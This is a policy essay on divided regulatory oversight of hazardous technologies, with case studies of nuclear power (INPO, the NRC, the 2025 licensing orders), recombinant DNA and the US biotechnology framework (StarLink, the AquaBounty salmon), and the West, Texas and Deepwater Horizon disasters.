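Utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member and grade it. It shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not with the public. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it a success. The main reason, as his title suggests, was that every utility knew after Three Mile Island that a serious accident at one plant could close all the others. Well-run companies therefore had a direct interest in the safety of badly run ones.

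It also helped that there were only a few dozen companies, running similar reactors. In the 1980s most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share embarrassing information at little commercial cost. The utilities' mutual insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover, so leaving would have been expensive.

INPO still needed the NRC. For years, INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting the company that ran it to change. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and its top executives left. Rees treats the NRC as a background threat that made INPO's private criticism hard to ignore. Peach Bottom suggests that the NRC sometimes had to act on that threat.

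The government also disagreed with the industry about how much it could leave to INPO. In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing its own binding rules, but a federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC also estimated in 1985 that poor maintenance had directly caused more than 35% of the abnormal events it had reported to Congress over ten years. The industry made substantial improvements and argued that no maintenance rule was necessary, but the NRC issued one in 1991.

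An industry's own inspectors can also miss the same problems as the regulator. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

An industry hoping to copy INPO would therefore need a regulator that could credibly shut its companies down. Companies that compete fiercely would also have more to lose by opening their plants or laboratories to one another, and they may not share the consequences of an accident as utilities did.

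### Several routes to a reactor

The federal government has recently made nuclear licensing less centralised. In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders on nuclear power. One requires the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. It also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the body that objected in 1956, to the minimum the law requires. The following month Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a legal cause. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 makes such a dismissal much harder to challenge.

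Other orders expand two routes that do not need an NRC licence. The Department of Energy can authorise test reactors built under its control, and the Department of Defense can authorise reactors for military use. The Army is to have one running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028. In August 2025 the Energy Department chose eleven projects for a pilot programme, aiming for at least three to start a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. That date is a national holiday, which is a strange choice of deadline for a safety review and recalls Strauss's invitation to the groundbreaking.

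A commercial power plant still needs an NRC licence, but the NRC must create a faster path for designs that either department has tested and shown to work safely. Its reviewers must look only at risks from the new use, not at those the department has already dealt with. Suppose the Energy Department and the NRC each miss 10% of dangerous design flaws, independently. If both examine a design in full, 1% of the flaws get past them. If the NRC has to accept the department's findings, 10% of the flaws covered by those findings get through, however careful the NRC is.

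The arrangement could also weaken the NRC indirectly if developers choose the easier route and the NRC comes under pressure to match it, much as happened with lenient bank charters before 2008. In January 2026 the radio network NPR reported that the Energy Department had rewritten its internal safety and security orders for the pilot reactors, removing more than 750 pages, and had shared the new versions with companies without publishing them. The cuts do not necessarily reduce safety, but the department inherited the AEC's promotional work, so when it authorises these reactors, the same agency is again both promoting them and approving their safety.

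There is also a serious argument for allowing several routes. The AEC's worst technical problem in 1971 was a lack of experimental evidence, and a small test reactor at a remote site can supply evidence that paperwork cannot. The department and its predecessors have also run many reactors in Idaho. Several routes need not weaken the strictest one if the NRC gets the test data and remains free to disagree with the department's conclusions. The May 2025 order gives the NRC the data but restricts its freedom to disagree. Nobody can yet judge the effect on safety, because the new reactors have hardly any operating record.

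Much also depends on the 1974 act's distinction between research and commercial demonstration. Congress gave the NRC power over the Energy Department's demonstration reactors when their purpose is to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. A company that tests a reactor it hopes to sell is close to commercial demonstration, and the department has an interest in calling the work research.

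### The biologists' pause

Genetic engineering began with no regulator. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from, for example, a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, but biologists appear to have followed it.

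The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments should not go ahead. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for an accident, which seems to have made them take the risks more seriously. The organisers left deliberate misuse, including biological weapons, off the agenda.

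The pause was impressive self-regulation, but the conditions were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and hardly anyone yet stood to make money from them. A scientist who waited a few months lost some time and perhaps a discovery.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and banned some experiments. The threat of losing grants gave universities a strong reason to comply, but the NIH had no way to enforce the guidelines on companies that took no federal money. Those companies could only promise to follow them. Genentech, one of the first firms to use genetic engineering commercially, had started two months before the guidelines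 were issued.

Even funded scientists sometimes broke the NIH guidelines. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public learned of the violation only later. It apparently harmed nobody, but it happened within a year of the guidelines' release, as soon as scientists were competing for a valuable result.

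The NIH guidelines also did not satisfy everyone living near a laboratory. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT in July 1976 and asked a panel of residents to examine it. The panel allowed the research to continue with extra precautions. In 1977 the city made the guidelines and those precautions binding on everyone within its limits, which the federal government had not done nationally.

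### A committee finds the gap and Congress leaves it

In autumn 1976, the Ford administration set up an interagency committee chaired by the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson. Its members came from the agencies that funded genetic engineering research and those that might regulate it. One of their tasks was to find out whether existing laws could cover private laboratories.

The committee reported in March 1977 that no law, or combination of laws, clearly covered all genetic engineering work. Workplace safety law protected employees but left out many people at state universities. The new Toxic Substances Control Act dealt with commercial chemicals and was poorly suited to academic research. Public health law gave the government power over communicable diseases, but officials would have had to argue that an organism might cause one when nobody knew whether it could. The committee recommended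 a new law that would put the health department in charge, require laboratories to register, and set national standards that would generally override local ones.

The agencies coordinated well. They took only a few months to identify a jurisdictional gap and agree on a remedy. They acknowledged that cooperation could not fill the gap, but they had no power to legislate.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, and none became law. The Carter administration wanted the health department to regulate, while Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether towns such as Cambridge could keep stricter rules. Scientists who had supported the pause lobbied hard against the bills because they feared that a statute would be slow to change and might punish ordinary research.

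New evidence helped them. Experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, argued that similar exchanges of DNA could happen in nature. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines the following year.

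Congress may have been right about the danger, since no known epidemic has come from this research. But if the original experiments were never very dangerous, which biologists could not have known in 1974, the good record is weak evidence that self-regulation works. The reassuring evidence also covered only particular bacteria in particular laboratories, not companies releasing engineered organisms into fields or people who wanted to cause harm. The NIH still had no legal authority over private research. When the Reagan administration assigned biotechnology products to existing agencies in 1986, it had to rely on laws that the committee had already found incomplete.

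## The United States biotechnology framework since 1986

By the early 1980s companies were preparing to sell engineered microbes, crops and drugs, and Congress had not passed a law about them. In 1984 the Reagan administration set up a working group of agencies, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy published the group's plan in 1986 as the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. Federal agencies still use it, so it is probably the longest trial of interagency coordination for a technology that people once feared could cause a catastrophe.

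### What the framework assumed

The working group concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. The interagency committee of 1977 had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but it had considered research in private laboratories, whereas the working group was mainly concerned with products on their way to market. Laws already covered foods, drugs and pesticides, however they were made. The group argued that these laws would protect the public sooner than a new statute could. It also thought that no single law could easily cover products as different as vaccines, crops and sewage-treating bacteria, and it did not want to hold back a new industry.

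A related premise was that agencies should regulate products, not the process of genetic engineering. A product's intended use would determine which agency reviewed it, so an engineered drug would go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) like any other drug. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences report supported this approach, finding no evidence that moving genes between unrelated organisms created unique hazards. According to the National Academies, a number of other countries instead regulate foods and crops because of the techniques used to make them.

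The framework made a single agency responsible for each use of a product where possible and named a lead agency where several had a role. For example, the EPA would lead the review of a microbe that kills insects, and the Department of Agriculture would join if the microbe might also harm plants or animals. The agencies agreed to lend one another scientists and to make their reviews equally rigorous. The White House predicted that the policy would reduce concerns about overlapping reviews (Reagan Library, 1986).

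In Camacho and Glicksman's terms, the framework aimed for authority that was dispersed and coordinated but mostly distinct. This spared companies duplicate reviews, but it also meant that often no other agency had the power to catch a danger the responsible agency missed.

The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, a group of senior agency officials, was supposed to keep the agencies' science consistent. Hoffmann (1989), a legal scholar, notes that it lacked the supervisory and review powers of a board considered earlier. The committee wrote common definitions, but the agencies adopted them only as far as their own statutes allowed. In 1986 the agencies did not yet agree on what counted as releasing an organism into the environment, the event many people feared most.

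### Who controls what

| Agency | Main law | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | Plant Protection Act (2000), which combined several older laws | Import, movement and planting of engineered plants that might harm other plants |
| EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (1947) | Pesticides, including those that engineered plants produce |
| EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | Engineered microbes used for other purposes, such as some industrial ones |
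| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) | Most food, animal feed and drugs, and some engineered animals |

The FDA also enforces the EPA's limits on pesticide residues in food. *Gaps, Inexperience, Inconsistencies, and Overlaps* (Mandel, 2004) counted at least twelve statutes and five agencies or services that governed engineered plants and animals.

The Department of Agriculture never fully followed the framework's principle of regulating products by their risks rather than by how they were made. Its authority over plants came from plant pest laws, so its regulations mainly covered plants engineered with genetic material from a listed pest. Conventionally bred plants with the same trait were exempt, and so were engineered plants made without pest material, even if they were just as risky.

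### One maize variety, three agencies

Insect-resistant maize is an example of how the agencies' reviews work together. Scientists copy a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, into the maize, which then makes its own insecticide. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) describes how the agencies handled such a crop. The Department of Agriculture later replaced its part of the procedure but restored the earlier version in 2025.

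A laboratory with federal research grants has to follow the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar conference. Under the 1986 framework, a company doing laboratory work with its own money could ask for a review but did not have to.

**Small field trials.** The developer must notify the Department of Agriculture or obtain a permit from it. Maize with a familiar trait usually qualifies for notification, which the department processes within thirty days. The developer must keep the plants from mixing with other crops. A trial of up to ten acres in total does not need an EPA permit, but none of the insecticide may enter food unless the EPA has set a safe limit or decided that no limit is necessary. Since 2006 the FDA has invited developers to submit new proteins for a voluntary early safety evaluation.

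For field trials larger than ten acres, the developer must also get an experimental permit from the EPA and submit data on toxicity and environmental effects.

Before selling the crop, the developer must register the insecticide with the EPA, which considers its effects on people and the environment. The developer normally also asks the Department of Agriculture to stop regulating the plant. It could legally sell the crop without doing so, but it would have to keep following the department's restrictions. By July 2008 the department had approved 73 of 113 such requests. Once the department approves a request, anyone can plant the crop without its oversight, unless new evidence suggests that the crop is a pest or a weed.

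Consulting the FDA about food safety is voluntary. The company compares the new maize with ordinary maize for allergens, toxins and nutrients, and sends the FDA a summary of its own results. If the FDA has no more questions, it says so in a letter, which is not an approval. The FDA had completed 72 consultations by July 2008, and in its experience companies wait for this letter before they sell a crop. The FDA can act against harmful food after it goes on sale.

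The only compulsory safety review of this maize as food is therefore the EPA's review of the insecticide. Maize engineered only to tolerate a weedkiller would not itself need any compulsory food safety review. Voluntary consultation with the FDA seems to work well for established companies, whose customers would probably refuse a crop without the agency's letter. It protects less against a developer who does not care about the letter.

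### StarLink

StarLink, made by Aventis CropScience, was another insect-resistant maize. Its insecticidal protein, Cry9C, had some features of known allergens. People had never eaten it, so no test could settle whether it would cause allergic reactions. In 1998 the EPA registered StarLink for animal feed and for industrial uses such as making ethanol, but not for human food. Aventis applied again for food use in 1999, and the EPA still could not rule out allergies.

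The split approval depended on keeping StarLink separate from other maize. The EPA required separate handling, buffer zones around the fields, and signed agreements with farmers. But farmers and grain merchants often use the same equipment for food and feed, and buyers accept 2–7% foreign matter in bulk maize. The EPA had authority over the seed's producer, Aventis, but not over the farmers who planted it, many of whom Aventis had not adequately warned. The Department of Agriculture had given up control of the plant by deregulating it, and the FDA had left the safety of plant-made pesticides to the EPA. Each agency had dealt with its own part, but none was responsible for ensuring that StarLink stayed separate.

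In September 2000 a group opposed to genetic engineering found StarLink in Taco Bell-brand taco shells, which Kraft Foods sold in shops. Kraft recalled more than 2.5 million boxes. StarLink was then found in many other foods, and companies eventually recalled over 300 products. Japan and South Korea rejected American shipments. The Centers for Disease Control investigated reports of allergic reactions and found no evidence that Cry9C had caused them.

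Aventis agreed to buy back the year's StarLink crop for about $100 million. Farmers later won a $110 million settlement and consumers one of $9 million. Estimates of the wider cost vary. One group of economists estimated that farmers lost $26 million to $288 million in revenue, while another study found that StarLink lowered the price of maize by 6.8% for a year. American farmers sold about $15.2 billion of maize in 2000, so a drop of that size would mean a loss of roughly $1 billion. The settlements compensated some of the same losses, so adding these figures together would exaggerate the cost.

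The EPA might have avoided this mistake in 1998 if it had needed a written opinion from agricultural officials on whether farmers and merchants could keep StarLink separate from other maize. One agricultural expert said afterwards that anyone who understood the grain system would have known that keeping it separate was virtually impossible, and the EPA later acknowledged that the split approval had been unworkable. A single agency could have made the same mistake if its pesticide reviewers had not asked its grain specialists.

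StarLink did little harm apart from the financial losses because Cry9C turned out not to be very dangerous, if it was dangerous at all. The system had not contained it, and campaigners discovered this about two years after the approval, through tests they had paid for themselves.

### A salmon reviewed as a drug

The company AquaBounty engineered an Atlantic salmon to produce growth hormone year-round instead of for about half the year, so that the fish grew faster. The main danger was environmental, since escaped fish might breed or compete with wild salmon. But the EPA and the Department of Agriculture both decided they had no authority over the fish. The FDA regulated the fish under the animal drug provisions of its 1938 law, reasoning that the added genetic material was meant to change how the animal's body worked and so counted as a drug.

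In 2004 Mandel doubted that this reasoning would hold up. The law covers a new animal drug only if experts do not generally recognise it as safe, and the salmon naturally made the hormone. The FDA had also decided that proteins added to engineered crops were usually safe because similar ones were common in food, which made it harder to treat the salmon's hormone differently. Even if the FDA was right about its authority, it could consider environmental damage only where this affected human or animal health, and it had few experts in ecology.

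AquaBounty opened its file with the FDA in 1995, and the FDA approved its salmon in November 2015. The FDA allowed the company to raise the fish only in tanks on land, although the company had planned to use net pens in the sea. Opponents sued. In 2019 a federal court in California held that the FDA had authority to regulate the fish as an animal drug. But in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn* (2020), the same court ruled that the FDA had violated environmental law by not properly analysing what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild. The court ordered a new analysis but left the approval in place, partly because the fish were unlikely to escape from the tanks soon.

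The rulings went against Mandel on authority, finding that the FDA had the power to act, but the agency's mistake on the main question, the environmental one, supported his point about expertise. The cause of the delay is less clear. Using an old drug law probably contributed, but political opposition and the novelty of the product also slowed the review, and a new agency might have faced both. Still, twenty years is a long time under a framework that relied on existing laws partly because they would work sooner.

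### Gaps, overlaps and inconsistency

Mandel grouped the framework's failures into gaps, overlaps, inconsistencies between agencies, and agencies working outside their expertise. Many of the gaps he identified arose because the rules depended on how a developer planned to use a product. For example, insects eating one maize variety would have been exposed to a known pesticide that the plant produced, but the EPA did not regulate the variety because its developer meant to use the substance in medical tests.

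In other cases it was unclear whether any agency had jurisdiction. Mandel could not identify an agency with clear power over engineered animals that were not meant for food or for making medical products. The Department of Agriculture could regulate insects released on purpose to control pests, but no agency oversaw how laboratories contained other engineered insects. Gersen describes gaps of this kind. Another early critic, Fogelman, warned that where jurisdictions overlapped, developers might seek out the most lenient agency.

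Mandel wanted Congress to close the gaps and assign each kind of risk to the agency that understood it best. He was most critical of leaving environmental questions to agencies other than the EPA. The National Research Council had found some of the Department of Agriculture's environmental assessments superficial, and critics doubted that a department promoting farming could judge new crops objectively.

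But his own account of the monarch butterfly shows that expertise is not always enough. Before the EPA approved insect-resistant maize, it assumed that few monarchs lived in maize fields and that little milkweed, their food plant, grew nearby. Researchers later showed that both assumptions were wrong. After laboratory tests in 1999 found that the maize's pollen could kill monarch caterpillars, the EPA quickly gathered new data. The risk to the population turned out to be low, so the agency's original conclusion was roughly right even though its reasons were bad.

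Mandel treats overlap between agencies mainly as a waste of money and time. That is convincing when two agencies ask a company for the same form, but a second agency with the power to block StarLink might have prevented its split approval.

### Monitoring after approval

GAO's 2008 audit found that the three agencies routinely coordinated. They had agreed on their roles and had ways to share information and respond to incidents, and most officials had no major concerns about their coordination. GAO was more critical of what happened after a crop left the laboratory.

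Unauthorised engineered crops had entered the food or feed supply, or crops meant for it, in six known cases since 2000. Outside testing revealed four of them and a developer's own testing revealed one. Government inspectors found the other in 2002, when they discovered engineered maize growing in a Nebraska soybean field. The company ProdiGene had engineered the maize to make a pig vaccine. About 500 bushels of soybeans from the field had already gone into a store of 500,000 bushels. The Department of Agriculture destroyed the whole store before anyone could sell it.

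From 2005 to 2007, inspectors examined about a third of the field trials that needed only notification, and they did not routinely test nearby plants for escaped genes. The EPA left most inspections of its trials to the states, and neither made them a priority. The Department of Agriculture recorded 712 violations or possible violations between January 2003 and August 2007, of which 98 might have involved a release into the environment. Developers reported most of these incidents themselves, so the record could easily omit violations by dishonest or careless developers.

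GAO also found no joint programme for monitoring crops after they went on sale. Outside experts had recommended one to detect genes spreading to weeds or drug-producing crops getting into food. The Department of Agriculture replied that its rules let it monitor only crops it still regulated. The EPA thought that crops making their own pesticides needed no further monitoring, and the FDA thought the same about food. As a result, no agency did the work, much as Buzbee's theory predicts.

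GAO recommended that the three agencies design a joint strategy that would concentrate on the riskiest crops. The agencies were unwilling to take on this new and expensive task, and agreed only to discuss a strategy if one became necessary. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. The agencies were willing to exchange information they already had, and in 2011 they signed a memorandum on sharing confidential information, which GAO had also recommended.

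### The case for the framework

The industry's trade association, BIO, said after the audit that two decades of use had produced no evidence of health problems and that more monitoring would waste public money. The framework had also allowed a new industry to grow. By 2008 engineered varieties made up about 80% of the maize and 92% of the soybeans that American farmers planted. Agencies had also adapted without needing new laws. After StarLink, the EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone and required developers to supply a quick test for each new gene. After ProdiGene, the Department of Agriculture planned up to seven inspections of each trial of a drug-producing crop.

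As with the early laboratory experiments, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the framework works if the products were never very dangerous. Four of the six unauthorised releases involved crops very similar to ones the agencies had already reviewed, so it is not surprising that the releases did no known harm. But the crops still escaped, which would be a reason to worry if a future organism were safe only while contained. The lack of monitoring also makes slow or subtle damage harder to detect. And because the framework was written for products that companies want to sell, its record provides very little evidence about people who would engineer an organism to cause harm, or about the separate rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

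The commercial record is better evidence, but it comes mainly from crops that fitted the old laws fairly well. The agencies reviewed dozens of insect-resistant and weedkiller-tolerant crops, while the salmon's review took twenty years. Coordination under existing law seems to work best for products that resemble those the laws were written for, which is a disadvantage when technology changes quickly.

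The agencies' ability to adapt also has limits. The EPA could end split approvals by itself because it already controlled them. The FDA proposed in 2001 to require companies to notify it before selling engineered food, but by 2008 it had not adopted the requirement and thought the voluntary system was good enough. The Department of Agriculture's attempt to modernise its rules went much worse.

### Revisions in 1992 and 2017, and a ruling in 2024

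The White House issued its first major revision of the framework in 1992. It told agencies to regulate an engineered organism only when the risk was unreasonable, meaning that the value of reducing the risk exceeded the cost of oversight. Agencies were to judge the risk by the organism's characteristics, not by the technique that produced it. This rule is sensible for familiar crops, whose risks agencies can estimate, but it is much harder to apply to a rare disaster, because the answer may depend on a probability that nobody knows.

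By 2015 the system had become hard for companies, especially small ones, to follow. The White House's *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (2016) describes how the Obama administration asked the three main agencies to clarify their roles. In January 2017 the administration published the updated framework, with examples showing which agencies would review different products. The update made the system easier to understand but gave the agencies no new legal powers, so it could not close the gaps it described.

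The Department of Agriculture finished its own new rule in 2020 after nearly fifteen years of proposals, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). The rule exempted plants with genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. This was closer to the framework's original principle, because identical plants would get the same treatment. More than 200 crops went through the new process in four years, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*.

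On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024), by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotechnology for farmers, reports that the court found significant errors in the department's decisions to adopt those exemptions and to leave out its power over noxious weeds. Congress had granted that broad power in the Plant Protection Act of 2000, but twenty years later the department still had not built it into its biotechnology rules. Closing this gap therefore did not require a new law.

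The ruling applied only to future decisions, so crops that the department had already cleared stayed on the market. The department went back to its pre-2020 rules, but developers had to wait while it restarted the old procedures. It reopened permits on 8 January 2025, notifications on 7 February and petitions for deregulation on 3 March, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, published by its plant health service, APHIS.

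Because authority was divided, the ruling did not affect the EPA's registration of plant-made pesticides or the FDA's power over unsafe food. A single agency with one rule for everything might have lost all its authority at once. But neither the EPA nor the FDA had a review that could replace the Department of Agriculture's, which was the main compulsory one for a crop engineered only to tolerate drought.

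### A proposed coordination office

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created to study biotechnology and national security, recommended a new coordinator. Its report made 49 recommendations and called for at least $15 billion of federal investment over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. Members of Congress introduced a bill to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. According to the commission's summary of the bill, *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act* (2025), the president would have 180 days to set up a government-wide initiative, with streamlined regulation as one aim.

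A White House office could settle some of the disputes that the 1986 committee had to leave to the agencies. It could also press the agencies to monitor crops after approval, which GAO had failed to persuade them to do. But the bill's main goals were national security, economic productivity and competitiveness. An office with those goals might treat a slow safety review mainly as an obstacle, and so face the same conflict between promoting and regulating a technology as the Atomic Energy Commission.

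Supporters tried to attach the proposal to other legislation. In August 2025 the House Rules Committee (2025) received a draft amendment that included the office and listed more than a dozen participating departments and agencies, from the National Science Foundation to the Director of National Intelligence. The annual defence act that President Trump signed in December contained several biotechnology measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026), but the broader initiative still lacked authorisation. In March 2026 the commission was still urging Congress to pass more of its recommendations.

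The House Rules Committee (2026) received another draft amendment in June 2026, which would have required the president to run the initiative through the Executive Office. More than a year after the original bill was introduced, its supporters were still trying to pass it as part of another bill. In July, a member of Congress introduced a narrower bill to put a biotechnology official in the State Department, who would work to strengthen American leadership abroad (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *House Bill Would Establish Dedicated Biotechnology Official in State Department*).

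## What accident inquiries and government audits found

Accident investigators read internal records and interview the people involved, so they can often establish which agencies knew about a danger and which could have acted. Government auditors ask similar questions without waiting for an accident. Their reports describe divided oversight in much more detail than statistics do, but they cover only a few cases.

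### The explosion in West, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire started at the West Fertilizer Company, which supplied farmers around the small town of West, Texas. About twenty minutes after the first emergency call, roughly thirty tons of ammonium nitrate exploded, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016). The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It also wrecked several nearby schools, which would have been full a few hours earlier.

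Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, is fairly stable by itself but can explode when a fire heats it and mixes it with soot or melted plastic. The West Fertilizer Company kept it in wooden bins, in a combustible building with no sprinklers or fire detectors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) examines why no regulator had objected. The Board investigates chemical accidents but cannot write rules or issue fines.

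The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had the most direct authority. Its 1971 standard covered any site storing more than 1,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, and the plant held up to 120,000. But the standard's title mentioned only explosives and blasting agents, and few people in the fertiliser trade realised that it applied to them. In 1997 a trade association wrongly told the EPA that the standard generally did not apply to them. OSHA had last inspected the plant in 1985, when it cited the company over ammonia, breathing equipment and record-keeping. Investigators found only 19 earlier inspections nationwide that had led to citations under the ammonium nitrate rules, and none between 1999 and 2013.

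Those rules were also weak. They allowed bins made of treated wood and required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged fertiliser. However, investigators knew of no ammonium nitrate explosion in the United States at a site that had complied with the rules.

OSHA had a stricter rule for highly hazardous chemicals, but the rule's list left out ammonium nitrate, even though it was reactive enough to meet OSHA's own criterion. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up for lack of resources. The plant also stored 34,000 pounds of ammonia, more than three times the amount that normally triggered the stricter rule. OSHA exempted the plant as a retailer because more than half of its income came from direct sales to users.

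The EPA required the company to plan for accidents with its ammonia, but not with its ammonium nitrate. The company's 2011 plan considered toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes, but did not mention fire or explosion. In the early 1990s the EPA had thought about covering reactive chemicals such as ammonium nitrate, but put this off because it had no good method for estimating the harm they could do outside a site. In 2002 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the EPA cover them, but more than ten years later the EPA had not begun to write a rule.

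In 1994 the EPA did list high explosives, a category that never included this fertiliser. Manufacturers sued, arguing partly that four other agencies already controlled explosives adequately, and the EPA removed them from the list in 1998. Companies can therefore cite overlap between agencies as a reason to remove a safeguard. The EPA also had a general power to act against companies that handled extremely hazardous substances unsafely. Investigators thought the EPA could probably have used this power at West, but the power was harder to apply than a specific rule.

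**Security.** Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had run a programme to protect chemical sites from terrorists. The plant held up to sixty times the amount of ammonium nitrate that companies had to report, but the company never filed a report, and the department did not know the plant had any until the explosion. A security inspector might have noticed the wooden bins, although the programme was not meant to look for fire hazards.

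**State and local government.** The Texas state chemist regulated sales of ammonium nitrate, mainly to prevent theft. Texas had no statewide fire code, and state law barred most smaller counties from adopting one. A 1986 federal law required companies to report hazardous chemicals to the state, a county planning committee and the local fire department. The company reported its ammonia every year but its ammonium nitrate only in 2012. The county left the plant out of its emergency plan because county and state officials misread an exemption for fertiliser sold to farmers. The volunteer fire department received the 2012 report but had never held a drill at the plant.

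In 2014 the Board's chairman blamed the company and regulators at every level of government, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Deadly Texas fertilizer plant explosion blamed on regulatory failures* (2014). The final report called the safety rules a "patchwork", as The Synergist's *CSB* (2016) notes. The agencies failed for different reasons. The EPA's accident rule did not cover the chemical. OSHA had a rule but hardly ever enforced it against fertiliser sellers. Homeland Security had a working programme but did not know the plant belonged in it.

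As with StarLink, nobody was responsible for the danger as a whole. Coordination could most easily have fixed Homeland Security's problem. The EPA had the plant on record for its ammonia, and the plant's 2012 report to the state listed the ammonium nitrate, so the department might have found the site by comparing records. Other agencies might also have reminded OSHA of its neglected rule. Coordination could not have added a chemical to the EPA's list, but the EPA could have done so itself by writing a new regulation.

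A single chemical safety agency might have kept one list of dangerous substances and one list of sites. But OSHA alone had two rules that could have covered the ammonium nitrate, and it left the chemical out of one and neglected the other.

The EPA and Texas inspectors also overlooked the ammonium nitrate. They and the company's insurer all concentrated on the ammonia, a toxic gas that could drift over the town. The plant may have seemed well supervised because several organisations were checking the same tanks. It is hard to know whether the owners would have acted on a warning about the ammonium nitrate. After buying the plant in 2004, they promptly corrected the violations that regulators pointed out, but their insurer dropped them in 2010 because they repeatedly ignored its safety advice.

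### What the order after West changed

On 1 August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to work together to improve chemical safety. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Labor and the head of the EPA led a working group that was to share information, work better with state and local officials, and modernise the rules. The group published advice on storing ammonium nitrate within a month and an action plan in June 2014. In December 2014 OSHA told its inspectors how to apply the 1971 standard to fertiliser plants and which types of business to look for.

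These steps were quick because they needed no new powers. They also cost little, which limited their effect. OSHA's guidance came with no money for more inspections, so it helped only if an inspector happened to visit a fertiliser plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board therefore recommended that OSHA carry out a minimum number of inspections each year in the regions with the most plants.

Changing what the law covered was harder. In July 2015 OSHA narrowed its exemption for retailers. By the industry's count, this would have brought more than 3,800 sites under OSHA's stricter rule because they held ammonia. The industry sued, and in September 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the change because OSHA had made it without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Neither OSHA nor the EPA had added ammonium nitrate to its main list by the end of 2015, and the EPA left it out again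 when it revised its rule in January 2017. In July 2023 Congress let the law behind the Homeland Security programme expire, which ended the department's power to inspect.

By 2015, Texas had required sellers to keep ammonium nitrate at least thirty feet from combustible materials and had allowed the state fire marshal to inspect their sites. It still had no statewide fire code, and nearly half of its forty ammonium nitrate sites were within half a mile of a school, nursing home or hospital.

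In May 2016, a few months after the final report, the federal agency that investigates arson announced that someone had started the West fire deliberately. This makes the Homeland Security programme seem more relevant, but it does not excuse the storage conditions, because a wooden building full of ammonium nitrate is dangerous however a fire starts.

### One agency with too many jobs

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, policed the safety of offshore drilling. The problem was that it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue.

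President Obama appointed a national commission, which published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011. The commission blamed the companies for avoidable mistakes, but also concluded that revenue had become the agency's dominant concern. The agency brought in billions of dollars a year, and Congress and successive administrations wanted more drilling. Its safety budget did not keep up as companies moved into deeper water, and its staff often lacked the training to question the companies' engineers.

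For example, the agency's rules did not require one of the rig's last safety checks or say how to interpret it. Before leaving the well, the crew needed to know whether the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean something was leaking in. The pressure did rise, but the crew explained this away and decided the well was sealed.

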